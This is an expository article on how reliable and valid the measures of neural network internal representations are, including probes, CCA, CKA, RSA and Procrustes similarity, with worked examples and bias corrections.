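# Validity and Reliability of Measures of Internal Representations in Neural Networks

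## Internal representations, the measures used on them, and the meaning of reliability and validity

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category label or the next word. Each layer of the network transforms a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers make up the network's internal representations. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience study them to learn how networks solve their tasks. They usually report the results as scores, such as how similar two networks' representations are, or how well a simple predictor can recover some property of the input from one layer. As with any measurement, a score may change when nothing of interest has changed, or stay steady while measuring something other than what its users believe it measures. Psychologists, who have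 long had to measure things they cannot see, use the term "reliability" for how free scores are from chance variation, and "validity" for how well the evidence supports what people take a score to mean.

Two networks can label new photographs about equally well but represent them differently, even when they have the same design and training photographs and differ only in their training seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data and the initial values of the weights (the adjustable numbers that govern what each layer does). In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) compared ten copies of an image-recognition network called All-CNN-C, varying only the random initial weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. Their early layers agreed closely, but agreement fell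 with depth. In the final layer, pairs of copies shared on average only 44% of the variance in how far apart they placed the images.

The 44% is calculated from activations, the numbers that each unit of a layer produces for each input. Mehrer and colleagues ran the same 1,000 test images through each copy, 100 from each of ten categories, and recorded the activations in every layer. The activations for one layer form a representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as R, with N rows and D columns. Two such matrices are hard to compare directly, because unit 7 in one copy may not play the same part as unit 7 in another. Mehrer and colleagues therefore compared rows within each copy, computing the distance between every pair of images, 499,500 distances in all. They then correlated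 the lists of distances from two copies and squared the result. Two copies score high if the same pairs of images are close together in both and the same pairs are far apart, even if their individual units respond differently.

### Similarity measures and probes

This procedure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is one of many similarity measures, which are formulas that turn two representation matrices for the same inputs into one score. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, covers 24 of them and describes many as ad hoc proposals that nobody had compared thoroughly with the existing ones. Every measure involves a choice about which differences between representations to ignore, and these choices vary considerably. Klabunde and colleagues point out that one might count two representations as equivalent if rotating one produces the other. But this stops making sense when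 the individual axes have meanings, as in word representations where one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". Similarity scores also compare only the networks' internal representations, not their outputs. Two networks may produce nearly the same outputs through dissimilar representations, as the copies of All-CNN-C appear to do.

A probe needs only one representation and labels for a chosen property of the input. The researcher freezes a trained network, collects the activations at one layer, and trains a separate predictor, usually a linear one, to guess the property from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the error rate of their probes for the photograph's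 category fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they tested.

Unlike a thermometer, which comes with a scale, a probe has to learn its scale from examples. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes that the resulting score depends on the network, the data used to train the network, the choice of probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. We can't tell whether that is high or low without a baseline, such as the score of the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

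### True scores, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the usual starting point for thinking about measurement error, splits every observed score in two:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the part that would recur if one could repeat the measurement indefinitely. The error is whatever else got into the score on this occasion. If errors average out to zero and have no correlation with the true scores, then the variances add up too, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from the true scores:

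reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose a research group measures probe accuracy in many networks. The networks' true accuracies have a variance of 8, in squared percentage points, and the random choice of test sentences adds an error variance of 2. Reliability is then 8/10, or 0.80. If the group measures each network four times with new sentences and averages the results, the true variance stays at 8 while the error variance drops to 2/4, or 0.5. Reliability rises to 8/8.5, or 0.94.

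The reliability of 0.80 depends on the networks measured as well as on the probe. If the networks had been more alike, with a true variance of 2, the same probe and sentences would have given a reliability of only 0.50. Reliability is also unaffected by an error that shifts every score equally. A probe that reads five points too high on every network would still have a reliability of 0.80, and averaging its scores would not reveal the error. Similarity measures can also have systematic errors. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), their raw scores can be biased when there are few inputs and the representations have many dimensions.

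Researchers cannot observe a true score, so they estimate reliability by comparing repeated measurements, and a measurement can be repeated in more than one way. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) examines the main options for word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in older language software. The gender bias scores it studies compare how close a word such as "poetry" is to a male word, such as "father", and to its female counterpart, "mother".

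Test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores over repeated occasions. Du and colleagues used training seeds as the occasions, and trained 32 sets of embeddings for each combination of text collection and algorithm. Inter-rater consistency, as psychologists call it, is agreement between scoring methods, and here three formulas replaced the usual human raters. Internal consistency is agreement among the parts of a single measure, such as the eight words that together stood for the concept of the arts. The bias scores were mostly consistent across seeds and across the words within a concept but mostly inconsistent across formulas, a difference that one overall reliability figure would have hidden. Generalizability theory, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies to probes, handles several such sources of variation in one analysis.

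### Validity

A measure can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to be reflected in test performance. They argued that when no single criterion settles what the attribute is, researchers must defend their interpretation of the scores by deriving predictions from a theory and testing them. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added that measures of one construct should agree even when their methods differ, and should be distinguishable from measures of other constructs. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated his 1989 definition of validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use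 of scores, rather than a property of the test itself.

Messick's point applies to probes. The same accuracy can be good evidence that a linear predictor can find grammatical number in a layer, but poor evidence that the network uses grammatical number. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) takes a stricter definition from work by Borsboom and colleagues, in which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. This definition raises the question of whether "representing images alike" refers to anything in the networks beyond the output of some formula.

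Textbooks describe several kinds of validity. Messick treats these as kinds of evidence for or against a single interpretation. Each has a counterpart in research on neural networks.

Content validity concerns whether the items in a test fairly sample the domain covered by the conclusion. In the All-CNN-C experiment, the items were 1,000 images spread evenly over the ten categories that the networks had learned to tell apart. This sample is reasonable for a claim about those categories but limited for a claim about images in general.

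Convergent validity is agreement among different measures of the same construct. Mehrer and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other definitions of distance, and agreement between copies fell with depth each time. *Visual perception of liquids* reports on 100 retrainings of a network that estimates how thick a liquid is from short films. Similarity there, measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), was highest in the first layer, just below 1.0, and lowest in the last, at 0.90. The downward trend therefore has some convergent support, but the level of similarity does not. The 0.90 and the 44% for All-CNN-C's final layer can't confirm or refute each other, because they come from different tasks, networks and scales. Even within All-CNN-C, the final-layer figure is 44% when the distance between two images depends on the correlation of their activations, and 74% when it is the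 ordinary straight-line distance.

Discriminant validity is separation between measures of different constructs. A part-of-speech probe's accuracy should reflect the network, not the probe's capacity to memorise which label goes with each word. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by training probes on arbitrary labels as well as real ones. The gap in accuracy between the two tasks, which they called selectivity, tended to be small for non-linear probes, so much of a high score from such a probe may come from memorisation. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which deals with social measures built from text embeddings, treats discriminant evidence as the primary diagnostic and stability as a prerequisite for it.

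Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that people care about for its own sake. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) evaluates similarity measures against two such outcomes: how well probes perform on the representations, and how well the networks perform on data unlike their training data. The measures sometimes predicted performance on the unfamiliar data, but on one challenge set none did statistically better than chance.

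### Reliable and still invalid

Reliability limits validity, since a score that is mostly chance cannot track anything, but a reliable measure can still be invalid. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by very similar methods, and validity as agreement between two attempts by very different methods. In one of their examples, which uses 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. These ratings correlated 0.74 with the classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The last correlation was low partly because the word test had a reliability of only 0.28. Even so, the classmates seem to have been consistently rating something that was not specific to courtesy.

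Probes can have the same problem. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network with random weights, designed to recognise handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers. This result would very likely repeat on another batch of digits. The error is a valid measure of how easily a linear predictor can separate the digits at a given layer, but not of what the network has learned, because the network had not learned anything.

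Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar gap in 17 language models, though they studied outputs rather than activations. They gave the models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. Scores were acceptably consistent when the researchers reworded the items, but less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. But the scores did not match the models' behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters for male and female candidates, and some of the correlations with behaviour were negative. The questionnaires all share a method, which, by Campbell and Fiske's argument, may explain why they agreed with one another but not with behaviour.

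### Measurement error or a different network

Training seeds don't fit this scheme well. Test-retest reliability assumes that the true value has not changed much between occasions, as Du and colleagues note. Retesting a person within a month measures the same person, but retraining a network from another seed produces a new network with different weights. If the two networks get different scores, the cause may be measurement error or a real difference between the networks, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

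Repeating the calculation on the same two copies of All-CNN-C with the same images gives the same figure. A new set of images would change the figure somewhat, and that change would be measurement error in the ordinary sense. Mehrer and colleagues interpret the disagreement between copies as real and describe it as individual differences, as one would with people or brains.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) trained 20 networks that differed only in their initial weights. They split the layers' representations into 36,596 dimensions and tried to predict each one from the activations of the other networks. For most dimensions the prediction failed almost completely, while a small subset appeared in every network. The statistical method could have missed relations that were there, but this is less likely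 because two other ways of matching the networks gave much the same pattern.

To separate error from real variation, a researcher has to repeat the measurement within each network as well as across networks. Suppose the networks in the earlier example, with a true variance of 8 and an error variance of 2, share one design and differ only in seed. Single scores from two seeds will then typically differ by about 4.5 points (the square root of 20), and four-fifths of the variance in that difference reflects real differences between the networks. Attributing all of it to measurement error would put the probe's error variance at 10 instead of 2.

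Which part counts as error depends on the claim. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about people, arguing that whether stable scores support or undermine an interpretation depends on the theory of the construct. If the claim is about one particular network, the differences between seeds are part of what the researcher wants to measure, and error can be reduced by using new test sentences. If the claim is about what networks of this design generally learn, those differences are also a source of error. Measuring a single network four times then leaves a variance of 8.5 around the design's average (8 from the choice of network, plus 0.5), whereas measuring four networks once each leaves 10/4, or 2.5. This supports Mehrer and colleagues' recommendation that neuroscientists base inferences on groups of networks instead of a single one.

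## What similarity measures compute and which differences they ignore

Suppose two networks each have a layer with two units and process the same four inputs. In network A, the layer's activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which form the corners of a square. In network B, they are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), which form the corners of a rectangle. Unit 2 responds identically in both networks, but unit 1 responds three times as strongly in network B. The similarity of the two representations is 1.00 under mean CCA, 0.89 under Procrustes similarity and 0.78 under linear CKA. All three values are correct, and they differ because each formula ignores different properties of the representations.

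A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if the change does not alter the score. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of changes, of which three matter most here. Rotations and reflections turn or mirror all the points together and preserve every distance. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by the same number, which preserves the ratios between distances. Invertible linear maps can also stretch or slant the points, as long as another linear map could undo the change. An invertible linear map can turn the square into the rectangle, but no combination of rotation and uniform scaling can. Most measures also subtract each unit's average activation first, so shifting all the points together does not change the score, though in the example the averages are already zero.

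Researchers who report mean CCA are in effect treating the square and the rectangle as the same representation, while those who report CKA are treating them as different.

### CCA and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for matching directions in two representations. It forms a weighted sum of the units in each network, choosing the weights that make the two sums correlate as highly as possible across the inputs. Then it looks for another pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. If this yields p correlations, ρ₁ to ρₚ, then

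mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

In the example, unit 1 takes the values 1, 1, −1, −1 in network A and 3, 3, −3, −3 in network B. Their correlation is 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. Unit 2 has the same values in both networks, so its correlation is also 1. The mean correlation is therefore 1.00, and it would be the same if the rectangle were a thousand times as wide.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued in *SVCCA* that a comparison of networks should ignore invertible linear maps. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can cancel any such map by adjusting its weights. A layer that receives the rectangle can divide its weights on unit 1 by three and get the same sums as it would from the square.

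Raghu and colleagues also thought that directions with little variance were mostly noise. Their variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps the directions along which the points vary most, enough to account for 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. In the rectangle, unit 1 accounts for 90% of the variance and unit 2 for 10%, so SVCCA keeps both and the score is 1.00. If unit 1 responded ten times as strongly as unit 2, its share would be just over 99% and SVCCA would discard unit 2. The score would still be 1.00, but it would be based on one pair of directions instead of two.

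Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, took a different approach to weak directions. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives them unequal weights:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + … + αₚρₚ) / (α₁ + … + αₚ)

Each weight α adds up how strongly a matched direction overlaps with the individual units of one network. Because the sum depends on the individual units, rotating that network's representation can change the weights, so PWCCA is not invariant even to rotation. Swapping the two networks can also change its value. PWCCA is 1.00 for the square and the rectangle because the correlations it averages all equal 1.

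*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) rejects invariance to all invertible linear maps. It proves that a measure with this invariance can't distinguish between representations whose units vary independently once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In the four-point example, the inputs can differ in only three independent directions after centering. Any two layers that each have three independent units cover all of these directions, so their mean CCA is 1 wherever they place the inputs.

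Their other objection is that stretching a representation changes what later layers learn from it, even though those layers could in principle undo the stretch. This happens because gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along directions with high variance. Kornblith and colleagues also observed that networks trained from different initial weights have similar high-variance directions, a regularity that CCA ignores. Raghu's and Kornblith's arguments are both sound, but they lead to different measures because Raghu's is about what the next layer could do with different weights and Kornblith's is about what training tends to produce.

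### Procrustes distance and linear CKA

Procrustes distance ignores only rotations and reflections, so it counts the stretch as a difference. If X is the representation matrix of network A and Y is that of network B, the distance is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. No rotation or reflection brings the square closer to the rectangle. Each of the four corners is 2 units from its counterpart, so the distance is √(4 × 2²) = 4.

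This raw distance grows if both networks double their activations. Researchers therefore often divide each matrix by its overall size first, and can then report a similarity between 0 and 1:

Procrustes similarity = ‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Each entry of the matrix XᵀY is the product of a unit's value in A and a unit's value in B, summed over the inputs. Here the entry is 12 for the two unit 1s, 4 for the two unit 2s, and 0 for the mixed pairs. The star stands for the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is 12 + 4 = 16. The overall sizes of X and Y are √8 and √40, and their product is about 17.9, so the similarity is 16/17.9, or about 0.89.

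Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same products but squares them:

linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is 12² + 4², or 160. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, so its Frobenius norm is √32. YᵀY has 36 and 4, so its norm is √1312. The product of the norms is about 204.9, so the score is 160/204.9, or about 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues took CKA from earlier work on kernel methods and made it a standard tool for comparing networks, partly because it matched corresponding layers of retrained networks much better than CCA did. They also showed that linear CKA is a form of CCA that weights each direction by the variance it explains in both networks. Other versions of CKA replace the dot products with a nonlinear function of distance, usually a Gaussian curve. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) point out in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* that these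 versions converge on linear CKA as the curve gets wider, so a version with a wide curve provides little independent check on linear CKA's results.

The three scores in the example differ only in how much the stretch counts. Because the axes of the square and the rectangle line up, each score is the cosine of the angle between (1, 1), which represents the square, and a pair of numbers that represents the rectangle. That pair is (1, 1) for CCA, which ignores the stretch; (3, 1) for Procrustes, which uses it unchanged; and (9, 1) for CKA, which squares it.

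### RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap

RSA starts from the distances between inputs. In the square, the four sides have a squared length of 4 and the two diagonals have a squared length of 8. In the rectangle, the squared lengths are 4 for the two short sides, 36 for the two long sides, and 40 for the two diagonals. Researchers compare such sets of distances in several ways, and the choice can make the same two sets look nearly identical or only weakly related. Here the cosine between the sets is 0.91. The ordinary correlation is 0.59, and squaring it, as Mehrer and colleagues did for All-CNN-C, gives 0.34.

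*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that another version of RSA is identical to linear CKA. This version subtracts the row and column averages from each table of squared distances, then computes the cosine between the tables. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Subtracting the averages removes the lengths and leaves the dot products multiplied by −2, a factor that doesn't change the cosine because it applies to both tables. For the square and the rectangle, subtracting the averages lowers the cosine from 0.91 to 0.78, which is the CKA score.

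Without centering, the lowest possible score can be above 0, which is misleading. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three inputs in which CKA is 0 but the uncentered cosine is about 1/3, and no arrangement of three points in a plane can make it lower. Because centered RSA and linear CKA are the same calculation, their agreement about two networks is not evidence of convergent validity for either measure. Williams's proof of this equivalence does not cover versions of RSA that compare the rank order of distances.

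Nearest-neighbour overlap disregards most of the distances. For each input, it lists the k closest other inputs in each network and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = average over inputs of (shared neighbours / k)

With k = 2, each corner of the square has the two adjacent corners as its neighbours. The same is true in the rectangle, however wide it is, because the opposite corner is always farthest away. The overlap is therefore 1.00, the same as for CCA. If the top edge of the square slides two units to the right relative to the bottom edge, two of the four corners each have one neighbour replaced, and the overlap drops to 0.75, while mean CCA stays at 1.00. A variant of the overlap measure divides by the number of different inputs on the two neighbour lists combined.

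The table shows which changes leave each score unaffected, with Procrustes similarity scaled for overall size and RSA using the correlation between squared distances.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Square and rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected only if the same directions survive the 99% cut | 1.00 |
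| PWCCA | can change | unaffected | can change | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | unaffected | unaffected | can change | 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | unaffected | unaffected | can change | 0.78 |
| RSA | unaffected | unaffected | can change | 0.59 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | unaffected | unaffected | can change | 1.00 |

### Similarity as agreement between read-outs

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) link the geometry these formulas describe to function, which is what people usually want to know about. They assign a target number to every input and fit a linear read-out to each network. The read-out is a weighted sum of the network's units, chosen to minimize the error on the targets plus a penalty. They then average the agreement between the two read-outs' outputs over randomly chosen targets. Scaled to run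 from 0 to 1, this average is exactly linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the read-out's weights, and the average of the squared canonical correlations if the penalty is on the size of its output.

In the four-point example, one set of targets separates the left corners from the right, and another separates the top from the bottom. With a penalty on weights, network A's read-out gives equally strong signals for both. Network B's read-out gives a signal nine times as strong for left versus right as for top versus bottom, because large activations need only small weights. The pair (9, 1) comes from this ratio. A third set groups opposite corners together, but no linear read-out can recover it from either network, so it adds nothing to the score.

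This result gives a CKA score a concrete meaning, though perhaps not the one its users have in mind, because it assumes that the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two nearly identical photographs of a dog would get unrelated targets, unlike in the tasks networks normally perform. Averaging over all such targets can also hide disagreement on the one task a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the best and worst cases, and suggest that comparing read-outs for a specific task may be more useful when researchers have a hypothesis to test.

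Agreement between read-outs also reflects what someone could extract from a layer, and is weak evidence of what the network does with that information. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that RSA, CKA and Procrustes all concern linear read-outs and were not designed to show that two networks share a mechanism.

Procrustes distance is stricter than average read-out agreement. Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably scaled representations is small, their read-outs must be close on average. But read-outs can be close on average even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the difference between the representations is spread over many dimensions. Suppose one network has a single strong direction and 100 weak ones, each with 1% of the strong direction's variance, and another network has only the strong direction. Half of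 the first network's variance has no counterpart in the second, yet linear CKA is 0.995, while Procrustes similarity is 0.71.

A score of 0.995 is sensible if the weak directions are noise, but badly wrong if they carry rare but important distinctions. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* reports a real case where removing weak directions barely changed CKA, even when it made probes significantly less accurate.

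### Outliers and shifted groups of points

The same dependence on variance makes CKA fragile when a few points lie far from the rest. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when a group of points moves together. They take a representation, split its points into two groups, shift one group in any direction, and compare the result with the original. As the shift grows, linear CKA approaches

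ρ/(1 − ρ) × (m/s) × √d

In the original representation, ρ is the share of points in the smaller group, m is the squared distance from that group's average to the overall centre, s is the average squared distance of all points from the centre, and d is the effective number of dimensions.

The rectangle is an example of such a shift. Moving the square's right-hand corners four units to the right and then subtracting the new averages produces the rectangle. Half of the points are in each group, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1. With m = 1, s = 2 and d = 2, CKA will not fall below the limit of 0.71, however far apart the two pairs of corners move.

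With more points, linear CKA can fall much further. Suppose a layer has 100 effective dimensions and one of 10,000 inputs, initially at a typical distance from the centre, is moved farther and farther away. Linear CKA between the original and altered representations then approaches about 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. Procrustes similarity would fall to about 0.01. Mean CCA would hardly change if there are many units and even more inputs, because all but one of the canonical correlations would remain at 1.

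Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the last layer before the output, they shifted the representations of one category at a time, in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted representations soon dropped to nearly 0, even though one linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the representation of a single photograph had a similar effect but required a much larger shift. In a related test with two artificial clusters, Islam and colleagues found that CKA fell as the clusters moved apart, while SVCCA stayed at its maximum. SVCCA's stability is only partly reassuring, because once the clusters are far enough apart, the direction between them can hold 99% of the variance, and SVCCA then compares only that direction.

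Researchers can also set CKA scores almost at will. Davari and colleagues retrained a network to keep its outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version with maximum similarity between all its layers, 85.4% for one with minimum similarity, and 85.5% for one whose grid of scores resembled a Christmas tree. In the maximum-similarity version, training had moved a set of points from one category away from the others, much as in their theorem, although the training objective did not specify this.

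CKA works as designed in these cases, because it compares arrangements of points, and moving a category a long way changes the arrangement. The mistake is to infer from a low score that two networks classify differently, or from a high score that they classify the same way. It is less clear how often this matters for ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their shifts may not arise in many applications, but they also cite a natural case in which a few dominant inputs produced the high CKA scores between the later layers of large networks.

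### One function with many representations

Davari and colleagues changed representations while roughly preserving what the network did. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a simpler kind of network in which it is possible to describe every representation that yields the same function. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, and multiplies that by W₂ to get the output:

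output = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but leaves the output the same, since Q and its inverse cancel. If Q triples unit 1, the square becomes the rectangle. Networks A and B could therefore give the same output on every input and still have a CKA of 0.78. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden layers have a CKA of 1.00 even if they compute different functions, such as when one distinguishes left from right and the other top from bottom.

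Braun and colleagues worked out all the weight settings that solve a task equally well. For most of these solutions, the task barely constrains the hidden representation. In a task about items in a hierarchy, they found weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant and still produced optimal outputs.

In two smaller sets of solutions, the training data determine the hidden representation except for rotation and reflection. One set contains the solutions with the smallest hidden activations and output weights, and the other contains those with the smallest weights overall. RSA is informative within each set because the distances between the inputs' hidden representations can't vary unless the task does. In random walks through the solutions, RSA scores stayed constant within these sets and fluctuated unpredictably outside them. A solution from one set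 was imperfectly similar to a solution from the other, even when both computed the same function.

Trained networks often resemble one another, so something must usually limit this freedom. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights limits it, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. With suitably scaled weight noise, the expected error grows with the total squared size of the hidden activations and the output weights. If the desired outputs are the coordinates of the square, this total is 10 for network A and about 41 for network B. Network B's large activations amplify any error in the weights that multiply them.

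The full proofs hold only for two-layer linear networks, which are far simpler than the networks used in practice. Demonstrations show that hidden representations in nonlinear networks can also change without changing the predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit did not change for any training image. Before the alteration, however, training from small initial weights had produced an orderly representation that reflected the task.

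Other proofs suggest that less contrived differences can also make CKA a poor guide to whether networks compute the same function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero for two networks with the same function, and lists duplicated and unequally scaled features among the things that affect linear CKA. According to a derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations limits their CKA to roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the noiseless representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

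### What mathematics can and cannot establish about validity

Counterexamples show that networks with a low CKA can compute the same function and that networks with a high CKA can compute different ones. The disagreement between equally accurate copies of All-CNN-C is therefore not a paradox. However, the counterexamples do not explain that disagreement, because the copies may also have made different mistakes.

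Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Researchers can therefore test similarity measures against differences in outputs, which, unlike representations, have a clear meaning. A particular measure may still fail to detect the difference between the representations if it ignores the properties in which they differ.

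Proofs can also identify conditions that would justify an interpretation. For example, RSA tracks function among linear networks with the smallest possible weights. Whether a given image classifier or language model comes close enough to an equivalent condition depends on the network and its training. Many developers penalise large weights, which moves networks towards such a condition, but no theorem establishes how close they get. The elephants and Christmas trees also don't show how common such representations are, since researchers had to search for them deliberately.

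Mathematics helps least with choosing the construct, the notion of similarity that a score is meant to measure. If the claim is that a new linear layer, trained without any penalty, could extract the same information from networks A and B, the stretch is irrelevant and 1.00 is the right score. If the claim is that the two networks are equally sensitive to errors in their weights, the stretch matters greatly. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity an ill-defined problem because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should reflect. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the notion of similarity behind it. This helps only if the measures differ in substance, and the results linking CKA, RSA and linear read-outs show that some of the most popular ones do not.

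## How sample size, layer width and sampling bias similarity scores

The scores for the square and the rectangle are exact because the example has only four inputs and two units. Researchers usually want to compare networks over a much larger population, such as all natural photographs, but can run only a sample of it. They commonly put the sample's activations into the formula as if they came from the whole population, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. For linear CKA, this estimate is too high when there are few inputs and many units. The error is systematic, so averaging over repeated samples of the same size does not remove it.

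Suppose two networks have nothing in common, and every activation in both is an independent random number. Over a large enough set of inputs their linear CKA would be 0. With n inputs and p units in each network, however, the plug-in estimate is about

p / (n + p)

The standard estimator of linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is biased upward, and the bias grows with layer width when the number of inputs is fixed. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of independent Gaussian noise score about 0.09 if each has 100 units, 0.50 if each has 1,000 and 0.80 if each has 4,000. A researcher who did not know about the bias could wrongly conclude that wide networks resemble one another more than narrow ones do.

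### Inputs compared with themselves

The bias arises because the formula compares each input with itself. Linear CKA can be calculated from two tables, K for one network and L for the other, which hold the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs:

linear CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j, including those where i and j are the same, which lie on the diagonals of the tables. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's activations, which is positive in both networks whatever they represent.

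With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units and activations of variance 1, each diagonal entry is about 1,000. The 1,000 products on the diagonal therefore add about 1 billion to the numerator. The other 999,000 products are negative as often as positive and nearly cancel. Every entry is squared in the denominator, so nothing cancels there. The diagonal contributes about 1 billion and the other entries about 1 billion more, so the score is about 1/2. With more units, the diagonal's share grows and the score approaches 1.

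Song and colleagues (2012) derived a correction that leaves out the diagonals. It replaces each sum in the CKA formula with

[ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣKᵢⱼ)(ΣLᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Here K and L are the tables before centering, with zeros on their diagonals, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the totals of row i in each. The second and third terms provide the centering without reintroducing the self-comparisons. For unrelated random representations, the corrected score is close to 0 and can be slightly negative.

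In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the correction on random numbers and brain recordings. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The plug-in score rose with the number of columns, while the corrected score stayed near zero.

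They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at the same 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that each was paired with the wrong image. The plug-in score fell only slightly, so most of it did not depend on how the brain responded to particular images. The corrected score fell to zero. Only the corrected score reproduced the established finding that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble its later layers. In separate recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the plug-in score was no higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, and the corrected score showed no similarity.

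### Units that go unrecorded

Brain recordings also capture only a small fraction of the cells in a region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that this causes a second bias, which makes the corrected score too low. On average it is about

true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/p₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/p₂))

where γ is the effective number of dimensions of each full representation and p is the number of units recorded from it. If two representations are identical and have 300 effective dimensions, recording 200 units from each gives a score of about 0.40 instead of 1. Recording 1,000 from each gives 0.77.

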